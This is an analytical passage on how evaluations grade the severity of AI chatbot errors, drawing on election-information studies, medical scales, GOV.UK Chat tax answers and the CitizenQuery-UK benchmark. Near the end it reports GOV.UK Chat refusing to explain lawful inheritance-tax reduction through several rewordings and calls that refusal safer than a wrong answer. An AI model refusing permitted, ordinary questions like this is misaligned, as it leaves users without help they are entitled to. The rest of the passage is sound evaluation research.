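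Gemma-3-4B and Llama-4-Maverick illustrate the point better than the paper's own example. Their error rates in the full results are similar, at 55.8% and 55.4%, but Gemma gave 371 answers graded 3 or higher, while Maverick gave 107 graded 2.5 or higher. Part of the gap could come from the grading, because the second judge often failed to return a grade for small models such as Gemma.

#### Checks that failed

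Wang set pass marks for several checks in advance and reports the failures. The most damaging failure concerns the number of grades. To pass, the models had to stay in nearly the same order when the nine grades were merged into seven, with a rank correlation above 0.85, but the correlation was only 0.43. With five grades it was 0.16. The ranking therefore depends on distinctions that people have trouble making. In a pilot study, the human rater reliably distinguished only six of the nine grades.

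The correlation between model size and slope also changes direction with the cut-off. With a separate cut-off for each model, it was −0.56 among 14 models, meaning that larger models tended to have lower slopes and so a larger share of severe errors. With a cut-off of 1.5 for all of them, it was +0.84. Wang's explanation is that larger models make fewer small slips, but a higher share of their errors are extreme fabrications. That may be true, but it isn't safe to summarize the result as "larger models make worse errors".

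Small errors also predicted large ones poorly, so testers need to count serious errors directly. Wang used each model's errors on easy questions to predict how many major errors it would make on hard ones. The correlation between predicted and actual counts was 0.44, below the required 0.75, and the prediction was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual count for only four of the 21 models.

### Falsity and harm

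ERRORQUAKE's scale runs from imprecision to fabrication, so it mostly grades how false an answer is. No grade accounts for what the reader could lose, although some of the anchors mention the reader. A grade of 1.5 refers to someone acting on the claim, and 0.5 allows for a date that is wrong in a harmless direction. The top two grades depend on whether the model invented something.

Answer A probably best matches 2.5, because the closing date is central to the question. Answer C would get the same grade. Answer B could too, since 2.5 also covers answers with several wrong claims. An answer that got every practical detail right but invented an anecdote about the minister would get 3.5, which is worse than the grade for the answer that costs someone £2,000.

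The wrong deadline could also rank much lower. If the answer is about how much the grant pays, the error fits the anchor for grade 1: a detail is wrong but the answer is essentially correct. A wrong tax-filing deadline mentioned in passing would also get grade 1, whatever the penalty for filing late. Wang's introduction contrasts a wrong publication date with a fabricated judicial opinion. That is fair for those two errors, but a wrong date can be the most harmful mistake in an answer.

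The study also found that 71% of the mildest errors were failures to recall a fact correctly and none were fabrications, while 39% of errors graded 2 or higher were fabrications. Wang concludes that severe errors differ from mild ones in kind, not in degree. The scale produces part of this pattern, because it reserves its highest grades for fabrication.

### Medical scales based on harm

In medicine, an error's severity usually means how much it could harm a patient. Yet *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of AI-written medical summaries, only one of which analysed the clinical harm that errors could cause.

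#### Scoring risky language

Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, published a way to score the potential harm of medical advice in February 2026. A program searches each answer for six kinds of risky language:

- instructions to start, stop or change a treatment
- warnings not to take or do something
- doses
- advice to seek or avoid urgent care
- names of high-risk drugs, such as insulin
- overconfident statements

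Each phrase has a weight, which Doshi set by hand. Discouraging someone from seeking care, for example, weighs more than general urgency. The score is:

Risk score = total weight of the risky phrases ÷ (1 + log(1 + length))

The logarithm makes padding much less effective than under claim counting. With natural logarithms, doubling an answer from 400 to 800 tokens (words or parts of words) lowers its score by about 9%, whereas under claim counting it halves the penalty for one false claim.

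Doshi tested the score on 200 invented patient questions, such as whether to take extra medication for a blood pressure of 170/100. The models were three sizes of FLAN-T5, a family released in 2022. Instructions about treatment appeared in 31% of the largest model's answers and 13.5% of the smallest's. Urgent-care language appeared in 33.5% of the largest model's answers and 0.5% of the smallest's. Scores also rose substantially when the prompt invited advice on managing a condition. These models are long obsolete, so the results are mainly useful for showing how the method works.

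The program doesn't check whether the advice is correct. "Go to the emergency room" gets the same score whether the patient has a mild cold or is having a heart attack. Doshi presents the score as a sign of potential risk and adds a separate measure of how closely an answer relates to the question, but that measure doesn't check correctness either. A version for public information might flag every deadline and eligibility rule, but "Apply by 13 March" and "Apply by 31 March" would then score the same. It could still help in choosing which claims to check first, including a closing date that nobody asked for.

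#### Grades from clinicians

Other researchers ask clinicians to find the errors. In the largest annotation of AI-written clinical notes, published in 2025 by Asgari and colleagues, 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports the study's main results, which were that 1.47% of the sentences in the notes contained hallucinations and that the notes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. These percentages don't show how many patients an error could have hurt, so some studies also grade severity.

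*A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) used three grades: 1 for a report with a clinically significant error, 2 for one with only insignificant errors, and 3 for an acceptable report. Three radiologists reviewed each case, and they often disagreed. When the researchers used the reviewers' consensus, the share of AI-written reports without a critical error rose from 95.4% to 96.9%, which means about a third fewer reports had one.

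*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke treatment, rated harmfulness on a three-point scale, separately from hallucinations and omissions. Separate scores can distinguish an answer with one very harmful error from an answer with several harmless ones, a difference that a combined score would hide.

Fox and colleagues examined AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the doctor's notes. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial products and collected 565 notes, most in August 2026 and the rest in June. AI models proposed 13,678 possible errors, and 5,898 passed a filter for importance. Two more AI reviewers then tried to refute each one, with a third settling ties. This left 618 findings, which affected 31.3% of the notes. Many concerned allergies or medication, and some notes of telephone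 calls described physical examinations that couldn't have happened.

The researchers graded nearly all of these findings against a written clinical rubric. To test the rubric, a doctor on the team graded 20 omitted facts without seeing the existing grades. On the three-level scale, the doctor's grades matched the existing ones 70% of the time and were never more than one level off. The doctor also regraded 20 of the surviving findings, agreeing with 16 of the grades and raising the other four. Both samples are small, and the doctor co-wrote the study. An independent clinician checked 12 other findings and confirmed that all were real errors.

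### How far graders agree

In Wang's study, people and LLM judges used the same scale, so their grades can be compared directly. Three people graded 519 answers from 15 of the models without knowing which model wrote each one. The table gives the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in grades that comes from real differences between answers rather than from the graders. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

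| Graders | Reliability |
|---|---|
| One person | 0.66 |
| Average of three people | 0.85 |
| One LLM judge | 0.37 |
| Average of two LLM judges | 0.55 |

Averages are more reliable because random disagreements partly cancel out. If R is the reliability of one grader, the reliability of an average of k graders is approximately:

k × R ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × R)

By this formula, Wang would need ten LLM judges to match the three people. But the formula assumes that the graders make independent mistakes, and averaging doesn't remove a bias they share.

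The LLM judges shared a bias toward grading too harshly. An expert checked 340 answers that the judges had graded 2, the middle of the scale, and found that a person would have given 33.5% of them a 0 or 0.5. The equivalent figure for human raters was 13.7%. The answers graded too harshly were typically correct but hedged, rounded differently from the reference, or missing a minor detail. A grader of practical answers might also be too harsh on a careful reply that tells the reader to confirm the deadline.

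Over-grading has the largest effect when severe errors are rare. In a pilot study of 100 answers, the judges caught every answer a person had graded 2.5 or higher, but only 18% of the answers they flagged at that level deserved it. Those percentages imply two severe answers and nine false alarms, so the perfect detection rate means little. Wang argues that the bias matters less for ranking models, and in the 519-answer study, the slopes from human and LLM grades ranked the models similarly (correlation 0.89). Over-grading still inflates any estimate of how many users would get a severe error.

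Translation annotators agree with each other less than Wang's raters do. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, measured agreement using F1, which is 1 when two annotators mark the same errors. Professional annotators' agreement on where errors occurred was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. The LLMs' agreement with people was 0.31 to 0.43 for major errors and 0.12 to 0.17 for minor ones.

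Much of this disagreement is about where the errors are. The professionals' F1 was only 0.51 even when severity was ignored. In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, three raters who looked for errors in AI-rewritten notes had a reliability of 0.64, just below the usual minimum of 0.67. Attribute errors are easier to grade, at least when an official source gives the right value, because graders can settle whether there is an error before they discuss its severity.

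Lommel and colleagues argue that disagreement about single sentences is inherent in language, and that trained reviewers converge over larger samples. That convergence is more useful to someone choosing a translation supplier based on thousands of words than to someone grading one closing date.

The instructions matter at least as much as the grader. Fox and colleagues re-reviewed 1,295 of their possible errors with the same model, evidence and settings, but replaced the strict instruction with a lenient one. The model then accepted 79.0% of them as errors, up from 9.3%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard. A severity result is hard to interpret without the exact instructions that produced it.

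A judge can also be consistent without being right. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o mini to grade invented words in speech transcripts as minor, moderate or severe. It ran the model five times on each case and reports high agreement between runs, with a kappa above 0.79. This kappa measures the model's agreement with itself, so a model that always called a wrong deadline minor would score a perfect 1. *HALAS* didn't compare the model's severity grades with people's.

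### The missing reader

In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) object to hallucination taxonomies in general, including those that grade severity, arguing that they "classify the *text*" by comparing it with a reference and leave out the person reading it. A reader may notice and ignore a hedged false claim but act on a confident one, yet the two claims can get the same label. The objection applies to ERRORQUAKE and to most translation scales. It applies less to MQM's critical level, which includes financial harm, although a grader still has to imagine who might suffer it.

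For their own scale, people use an AI system and then respond to ten statements about its accuracy, sources, logic, presentation and response to correction. In the main study, 193 people completed 386 evaluations. Responses were consistent across the statements, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87 out of a maximum of 1. On a scale from −1 to +1, people rated the systems' factual accuracy at 0.34, their sources at 0.18 and the honesty of their presentation at 0.09.

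Müller and colleagues make clear that these are measures of trust. They didn't check whether the answers were true, and they don't yet know whether perceived reliability tracks actual reliability. The car-buying experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues suggests that it may not for attribute errors. An applicant who trusted Answer A would probably rate it highly before the grant closed.

A grader who wants to take the reader into account has to specify who is asking and what they would do with the answer. Some election researchers, for example, grade an error by what would happen to a voter who followed the wrong answer.

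## Voting information: grading errors by what would happen to the voter

Voting questions suit this kind of grading better than most practical questions. The voter names the state and usually means the next election, so the subject of the question is seldom in doubt. Election offices publish the correct details, and a wrong date, place or document can keep a vote from counting. Several groups have tested chatbots on these questions since 2024. Most report separate figures for wrong answers and for harmful, misleading or incomplete ones, but they define these categories differently.

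### Rating accuracy and harm separately

*Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) reports a day of testing organised by the AI Democracy Projects in January 2024. Working in small teams, more than 40 election officials and other experts put 26 questions to five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, and voted on each of the 130 answers. All five models are now obsolete.

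The teams voted separately on whether each answer was inaccurate, incomplete, harmful or biased. "Inaccurate" meant misleading or untrue. An answer was "harmful" if, among other things, it "interferes with a person's access to their rights". Majorities rated 51% of the answers inaccurate, 40% harmful, 38% incomplete and 13% biased. So at least 11% of the answers were rated inaccurate but not harmful, a difference that an accuracy rating alone would miss.

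GPT-4 had by far the lowest rate of inaccuracy, at 19% (five of 26 answers), but 15% of its answers (four of 26) were rated harmful. These counts are too small to show that its errors were worse than other models' errors, but they show that a model with a low error rate can still make harmful errors.

When asked how to register to vote in Nevada, four of the five models wrongly put the deadline weeks before the election, although Nevada has allowed people to register on election day since 2019. Francisco Aguilar, Nevada's secretary of state and one of the testers, said that anyone who used the chatbot close to the election "would have never voted".

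The Nevada error has the same direction as the one in Answer C, which gives a closing date that is too early. The harm from a wrong deadline depends on when people ask as well as on the direction of the error. Answer C is nearly harmless to someone who asks before 6 March, because they only hurry. But someone who asks on 10 March is told that the grant has already closed and probably doesn't apply, although three days remain.

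However, the harm rating covered more than lost votes. When a team asked whether there was voter fraud in Georgia, Claude answered that it had no definitive evidence either way. The raters called this extremely harmful because it supported people who deny election results. The 40% therefore includes both answers that could stop someone from voting and answers that could damage trust in elections.

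Raters found harm hard to judge. 49% of the answers were called harmful by at least one team member, but only 40% by a majority. The raters also knew which model had written each answer, which could have influenced their ratings. Meta called the analysis "meaningless" because the testers used Llama 2 through its developer interface (API) rather than Meta AI, the company's public chatbot.

### Four codes for one answer

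A much larger test appeared in September 2026, before that year's US midterm elections. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research nonprofit, tested six models in ten states. For each state, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary voter questions, such as whether someone else can return your ballot, and five leading questions about disputed claims. Each model answered every question once in English and once in Spanish in June 2026, which produced 2,400 answers, including 1,800 to the ordinary questions.

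Before any grading, the researchers used official sources to write a full reference answer to each ordinary question. It included the deadlines, exceptions and expected rule changes that a voter would need to know, so the graders could catch omissions as well as false claims. An LLM then compared each answer with its reference and pointed out possible problems, and seven analysts gave each answer one of four codes:

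| Code | Definition | Share in English |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, specific and clear | Current, correct and complete for what the question asks | 71% |
| Ambiguous, hedging or incomplete | The core answer is right, but a voter who follows it could have a ballot rejected, miss a deadline or be turned away | 16% |
| Outdated | Presents details of an earlier election, or a law that has recently changed, as current | 6% |
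| Verifiably inaccurate | Contradicts the reference, presents a conditional outcome as automatic, or invents a requirement, deadline, document or contact | 6% |

The shares don't add up to 100% because of rounding. Each answer gets a single code, so padding can't dilute an error the way it does under claim counting.

### What the 12% headline leaves out

De la Fuente and colleagues add the outdated and inaccurate answers and conclude that 12% of English answers could seriously mislead voters and affect their ability to vote. That total excludes the incomplete answers, although "incomplete" is the only code defined by what could happen to the voter. If the definitions are read literally, at least 16% of answers could cause someone to lose their vote, and as many as 29% could if every outdated or inaccurate answer is included.

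But 29% is probably too high. The report also describes the incomplete answers as accurate but lacking useful information, with varying potential severity. Some left out only a helpful detail. Others failed to mention that a voter without the required identification can cast a provisional ballot, which officials count only after checking that the person was entitled to vote. The analysts seem to have used the code more broadly than its definition suggests.

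The outdated and inaccurate codes have the opposite problem, because their definitions don't mention consequences at all. Errors that the study describes range from a wrong election date to an unnecessarily strict rule. The last column here is an inference about what a trusting voter would do:

| What one or more models said | Actual rule | Likely effect on a voter |
|---|---|---|
| Election Day is 4 November 2026 | 3 November | Arrives a day late |
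| Arizona voters have five business days after Election Day to fix a mismatched signature | Five calendar days | May fix it too late |
| Anyone can return another person's ballot | Some states restrict this, with criminal penalties | May break the law |
| Pennsylvania can reject a mail ballot solely because the envelope has no date or the wrong one | A 2025 court ruling prevents this | Takes extra care, or thinks a valid ballot is lost |
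| In Minnesota, the witness for an absentee ballot must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary | Any US citizen aged 18 or over can be the witness | Has more trouble finding a witness |

A voter who believed the Arizona error could miss the deadline for fixing a signature after the general election, because this seemingly small error would put the deadline at 10 November instead of 8 November. The Minnesota error makes voting harder than it needs to be, but most people who believed it would probably still cast a valid ballot. Both errors fall within the 12%.

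The share of English answers that could cause someone to lose their vote is therefore uncertain. The published totals don't divide the incomplete answers by severity or separate the harmful false statements from the harmless ones. ISD offers the answers and codes to researchers on request, so someone else could make these distinctions.

### Results by model and language

The models differed widely. This table shows the share of English answers that were accurate and complete, and how far that share fell in Spanish:

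| Model | English | Fall in Spanish, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | More than 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 24 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 23 |

DeepSeek relied most on old information. A fifth of its English answers were outdated, and it referred to the current election cycle as 2025 in 36 answers.

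Across all six models, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish. The headline measure, the share of outdated and inaccurate answers, captures only 6 points of this gap, rising from 12% to 18%. The rest came from incomplete answers. Spanish speakers more often got the right core answer without the deadline, exception or list of documents they needed to act on it. When asked in Spanish whether people could vote by mail, the models gave a complete and accurate answer only 42% of the time, 35 points less often than in English.

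The choice of measure also changes which state ranks first. Pennsylvania had the highest share of fully accurate answers, but 16% of its answers were outdated or inaccurate. Georgia had the lowest share of outdated or inaccurate answers, at 7%.

### Where the errors came from

Errors clustered on four questions, each answered with outdated or inaccurate information in seven to nine of 12 attempts (six models in two languages). One was about fixing a signature in Arizona, where a temporary law had changed the deadline for elections held from 2024 to 2026. Every model except Gemini gave the old deadline.

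Because five models from different companies made the same mistake, de la Fuente and colleagues suspect that current information was hard to find online. In Ohio and North Carolina, by contrast, the best models were accurate more than 80% of the time and the worst 30% or less, so differences in ability more likely explain the errors there.

Models also handled the same rule differently depending on the question. Utah asks voters to write four digits of an identification number on a mail ballot, but in 2026 officials can use the signature to verify a voter who leaves them out. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. In answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 mentioned the four digits, and only 4 of those 9 explained the signature check. A benchmark with only the direct question would miss most of these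 omissions, which is a general weakness of short-answer tests.

### False rumours

The researchers used a different scale for the 600 answers to leading questions, such as why Michigan opposes cleaning its voter rolls. The best code went to answers that refuted the false claim, acknowledged the concern behind it and sent the reader to a reliable source. The worst went to answers that affirmed the claim and encouraged the reader to change their behaviour. An LLM assigned these codes, and analysts checked 5% of them.

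The models refuted 91% of the claims in English and 89% in Spanish, and affirmed 1% and 2% respectively. They were most reliable on specific claims about past election fraud, probably because journalists and fact-checkers have covered those claims heavily. A good result on famous rumours therefore doesn't show that a model will give the right registration deadline for this year, which voters more often need.

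### How far the ISD results apply

De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recently changed rules, lawsuits or a history of controversy, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be nationwide. They asked each question only once per model and language, and they warn readers to treat differences between models and states as indicative, not exact.

The analysts used APIs to test five of the six models. The companies' own apps may add instructions and election safeguards that the APIs lack. Meta offered no comparable access, so the analysts typed the questions into its chatbot by hand, which makes Muse Spark's results harder to compare with the others.

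Democracy Works (2026), a nonprofit that supplies voting information, announced in May that OpenAI would show the nonprofit's data to people who asked about voting that autumn. Tests run in June may not reflect that change.

The coding also involved judgment. Analysts rechecked a sample of 300 answers for consistency and compared another 300 across languages, but the study's methodology gives no agreement rate. Disagreement seems most likely over whether an answer is complete or incomplete, and that boundary affects the results most because more answers fall just beyond it than beyond any other.

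### Separating wrong from misleading

An October 2026 study by the consulting firm Dewey Square Group for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) counted misleading errors separately from other errors. NPR, the US public radio network, covered the study on 2 November, the day before the midterms. The news site Bot Mutiny summarised NPR's story in *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

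The researchers tested seven chatbots and search tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews. Of the answers about how, when or where to vote, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate. Fewer than half of these faulty answers (5.9% of the total) had errors that could mislead a voter, for example by making them turn up on the wrong day, miss a deadline or leave out a required step.

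Bot Mutiny gives these examples but not the rule behind the second figure, so it is unclear how the graders would treat a deadline that was too early or a correct answer that omitted a step. In their clearest example, which resembles Answer A, Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones.

Performance depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran some tests through an API. IFPG said it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers to election questions. OpenAI objected to NPR's story, but it was apparently criticising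 a separate experiment in which NPR tried to get chatbots to recommend candidates.

The overall error rate is close to the 12% that de la Fuente and colleagues found in English, but the two studies classify errors differently. ISD describes all of its outdated and inaccurate answers as potentially misleading. If the same proportion of them were misleading as in the Dewey Square study, only about 5% of ISD's English answers would be both false and misleading. This isn't a reliable estimate, because the studies used different questions and models, but it shows how much a headline can change with the definition of "misleading", even when the number of errors stays the same.

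### When accuracy reaches 100%

*AI and Elections* (2026), by the nonprofit States United, reports two rounds of tests on ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries. In September and October 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, none of the answers from either did.

Part of Google's improvement comes from a change of format. In early February, Google began replacing many of its written answers to election questions with lists of links. All 79 answers that the researchers collected while signed in to one Google account were lists of links. These lists can't get a deadline wrong because they don't state one. Answer A likewise reached full factual precision once it no longer included a closing date.

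ChatGPT kept writing full answers, so its result is better evidence of progress. The two rounds aren't directly comparable, though, because the second covered a wider range of questions and three states instead of six.

The second round also recorded whether answers were complete. ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, and Google's written answers did so 44.4% of the time. Arizona was the hardest state. It had at least nine declared candidates at the time, more could still enter, and none of the written answers named them all.

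These lists are incomplete in a different way from ISD's incomplete answers. Someone who sees only some of the candidates can still cast a valid vote, and the full list is on the ballot, so the harm is to their choice of candidate. As Thania Sanchez of States United explained in CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts*, a voter who sees two names may assume that nobody else is running. This harm would not register on a severity scale based on whether a vote counts, but a scale based on how well informed voters are might rate it as severe.

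For States United, the most important measure is whether an answer mentions the state's official election website. ChatGPT did so in 39.4% of its answers and Google in 55.6% of its written ones. ChatGPT's rate rose to 88.2% when asked for the nearest polling place, which it couldn't identify without an address. A link can help readers catch a wrong date only if they follow it. In the car-buying experiment, few people checked a wrong figure until the tool marked it as doubtful.

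The zero error rate is consistent with ISD's results. States United mostly asked basic questions, such as when the primary is or how to register. ISD also asked about provisional ballots, mismatched signatures and missed deadlines, where the right answer often depends on the voter's circumstances. ISD counted an answer as inaccurate if the answer left out such a condition and presented the outcome as automatic. Someone checking each fact separately could easily miss that kind of error.

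### The grant example under each scheme

None of these studies graded answers about grants, but their definitions suggest how such answers would probably be graded. The table assumes the applicant asks in February, before any of the dates has passed.

| Answer | Angwin and colleagues | De la Fuente and colleagues | Dewey Square Group | States United |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: closing date too late | Inaccurate and harmful | Inaccurate, or outdated if it is last year's date | Wrong and misleading | Inaccurate |
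| B: wrong founding year and minister | Inaccurate | Probably accurate | Wrong | Inaccurate |
| C: closing date too early | Inaccurate | Same as A | Wrong | Inaccurate |
| A with the closing date left out | Incomplete | Incomplete | Unclear | Incomplete |

Answer B probably passes under ISD's scheme because the reference answer lists only what a person needs to know, and an applicant doesn't need the founding year. Answers A and C still get the same code under that scheme. Graders using the schemes with a separate judgment of harm can tell A and C apart, but only if they consider the direction of the error and the date of the question.

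The table also shows why a single accuracy figure can overstate the danger to voters if it counts harmless errors like those in Answer B, and understate it if an answer leaves out the deadline. Dewey Square's second figure corrects for harmless errors, and ISD's code for incomplete answers corrects for omissions. A test that reported both separately would be more useful than one that reported only one of them.

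A failure rate that combines too many faults can obscure how often voters would be misled. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a test of four chatbots by the company Forum AI. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. A voter can't use the 90% figure to judge how likely a chatbot is to give the wrong polling date, because an answer with every date right could still fail for its sources.

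### Predicted and actual consequences

In all of these tests, researchers judged what *could* happen to a voter. None tracked whether people who used a chatbot went on to miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. Aguilar's warning about Nevada applies only to voters who believe the answer, don't look elsewhere and don't hear from the election office in time. Some voters would, but the tests didn't measure how many.

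Two other studies looked at voters directly, but neither shows what happens to someone who gets the wrong registration deadline. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly assigned California voters to use either a chatbot or an ordinary digital voter guide around the November 2024 election. The questions were about ballot initiatives, not about how to vote. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* examined how using AI for political information affected people's knowledge of the issues.

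Researchers could ask volunteers to plan how they would vote in an invented state, give some of them answers with planted errors, and count how many of the resulting plans would fail. The state would have to be invented because giving real voters false deadlines before an election would be unethical. Varying the date when volunteers ask would also show how often a falsely early deadline makes people give up.

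## Tax, benefits, prices and opening hours: what tests of real assistants found

On 14 May 2026, the British government launched GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot in the GOV.UK app that answers questions from the government's published guidance. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which built it, reports in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) that more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions since a quiet release in March, most often about tax, driving and benefits. GDS also reports that the chatbot's answers are 90% accurate, up from 76% in the earliest test.

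### What "90% accurate" means

GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the figure comes from assessments by subject experts and automated tools. An answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards of content published on GOV.UK. Many of the inaccurate answers address only part of the question.

This test is stricter than counting claims, because one wrong claim can fail the whole answer, and adding correct claims doesn't change that. If every answer had 20 claims and errors fell at random, 99.5% of claims would have to be right for 90% of answers to pass. But a pass-or-fail mark treats all failures alike. Answers A, B and C would probably all fail, as would a version of Answer A that left out the closing date.

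GDS could publish more detail. Its *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria for judging answers, including factual accuracy and factual completeness as separate criteria. The chatbot's transparency record, *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025), describes an LLM judge that measures factual precision and factual recall. The 90% figure counts wrong and incomplete answers together, and none of the listed measures grades errors by how much they could harm the reader.

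GDS reports that the chatbot answers 88% of questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the questions it answers, then out of 100 in-scope questions, about 79 get an accurate answer, nine get an inaccurate one and 12 get none.

An official watchdog found that the IRS, the US tax authority, collects unreliable data on how well its chatbots perform, as reported in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026). *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* (Cohn, 2026) points out that wrong answers could lead people to file incorrect tax returns.

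### The childcare answer

Around the launch of GOV.UK Chat, *The Times* reported criticism of it from Dan Neidle, a tax expert and former tax lawyer. One test question was about how a £1,000 rise in income from £99,000 would affect someone's eligibility for Tax-Free Childcare, a scheme that adds government money to what working parents pay for childcare. *The model is not the service* (2026), an opinion piece from Bearing & Course Advisory, paraphrases the reply as saying that the person would remain eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit affecting them at that level.

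Parents can't use the scheme if either expects an adjusted net income of more than £100,000 in the tax year. Adjusted net income is taxable income minus certain deductions, such as some pension contributions. A £1,000 rise would take this person to exactly £100,000, still within the limit, so the chatbot's conclusion could be right. It would be wrong if the person also had a little taxable interest from savings and no deductions to offset it.

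Whether the stated reason was false depends on the exact wording. "The scheme has no upper limit" is false, while "No limit affects you at £100,000" could be true but omits that one more pound would end the person's entitlement. A reader could easily take the second statement to mean the first.

The written answer *Childcare* (2026), published by the UK Parliament, puts the scheme's value at up to £2,000 a year for each child, or £4,000 for a disabled child. A parent who gets the full £2,000 for each of two children could therefore lose £4,000 a year if a rise took their earnings to £100,001 instead of £100,000. Going over the limit also ends some parents' funded childcare hours.

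Parents who know about the limit can often avoid crossing it, and Professional Paraplanner's *Frozen childcare threshold catches more families* mentions paying more into a pension as one way. A parent who believes there is no limit has no reason to do this. The scheme requires parents to confirm every three months that they still qualify, so some would find out then, but possibly too late to change their income for the year.

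A grader who checked only the conclusion would pass this answer, and a metric that counts claims would mark at most one as wrong. A tester would have to ask about incomes on both sides of the limit to catch the error reliably.

Which? found a similar problem at another threshold. It asked GOV.UK Chat whether people start paying income tax when they earn £12,570 a year, and the chatbot said no. That is correct, because tax starts only above that amount, but it could mislead someone who wants to know when deductions begin. Both answers are correct at the threshold but unhelpful to someone earning slightly more. Much less money is at stake here, though, because the first pound above £12,570 normally costs the earner 20p in tax, while the first pound above £100,000 can cost thousands in lost childcare support.

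The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology told National Technology News (*UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*) that the chatbot had given appropriate responses to Neidle's questions. That is a reasonable defence of the conclusion about childcare, at least for someone with no other income, but a weaker one of an explanation that leaves out the limit. In its press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, the government promised "clear, reliable answers" and named childcare among the subjects, although the app tells users to check the original guidance.

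### Tests by tax specialists

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which works on behalf of taxpayers who can't afford professional advice, tried the chatbot in May. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) gives three examples:

| Question | Answer | LITRG's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Do I need to file a tax return for £5,000 of bank interest? | This is below the £10,000 threshold, but other factors may apply | Correct and useful |
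| Is capital gains tax due if I give a house to my sister? | No | Wrong: a gift generally counts as a disposal at market value, so tax may be due |
| Do I have to repay my winter heating payment if my pension is £33,000? | No, but check whether your income is over the threshold | Potentially misleading: the £35,000 limit applies to total taxable income |

The third answer is right only for some people, because anyone with more than £2,000 of other taxable income would be over the limit. The chatbot then suggested checking and linked to the correct guidance, but LITRG worries that people will stop reading after the word "No".

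The two faulty answers could cost people very different amounts, though an accuracy rate would count each as one failure. The heating payment is worth a few hundred pounds at most, and repaying it leaves the person no worse off than if they had never received it. Capital gains tax on a house can run to thousands of pounds. Someone who gives a house away also gets no money from it to pay the tax, and can't easily take the house back.

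LITRG's results suggested an accuracy below 90%, but LITRG notes that its sample was much smaller than the government's and covered only tax. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) adds that the chatbot doesn't draw on the tax authority's internal manuals, which explain many rules in more detail than the public guidance.

Which? found mostly omissions. When asked about tax on rental income, the chatbot correctly gave the £1,000 tax-free allowance, the reporting limits and the 5 October deadline for new landlords to register. It didn't say that landlords must choose between the allowance and deducting actual expenses, or mention new digital reporting rules for those earning over £50,000. When Which? asked directly about the digital rules, the chatbot gave the thresholds and dates in detail. The election researchers found the same pattern with Utah's rule on mail ballots.

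The chatbot refused to explain how to reduce inheritance tax, even after several rewordings of the question. A refusal like this leaves the user to look elsewhere, which is less useful than a correct answer but safer than a wrong one.

### CitizenQuery-UK

These tests used a handful of questions. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) built a much larger set, CitizenQuery-UK. They collected the text of 2,781 GOV.UK pages and had a language model write questions and answers from it, imitating the way people ask for advice online. The set has 22,066 pairs, each written for an invented person with a given age, income, education and part of the UK.

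The researchers tested 11 models, seven of them on 7,355 questions and the four from OpenAI's ChatGPT range on 500. Unlike GOV.UK Chat, the models had to answer without looking anything up. Scoring took four steps:

1. A small classifier identifies refusals and sets them aside.
2. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, splits each remaining answer into claims. It has already split the reference answer in the same way.
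3. The same model marks a claim as supported only if the reference answer backs it up.
4. The program calculates F1@K, with K set to the number of facts in the reference answer.

The table gives the results for five of the models when they received only basic instructions. "Extra claims" is the average number of claims in an answer beyond the number in the reference.

| Model | Average F1@K | Median F1@K | Extra claims | Refusals |
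|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.873 | 0.923 | 16.6 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.923 | 6.7 | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.815 | 0.897 | 5.4 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.810 | 0.956 | 14.2 | 0.2% |
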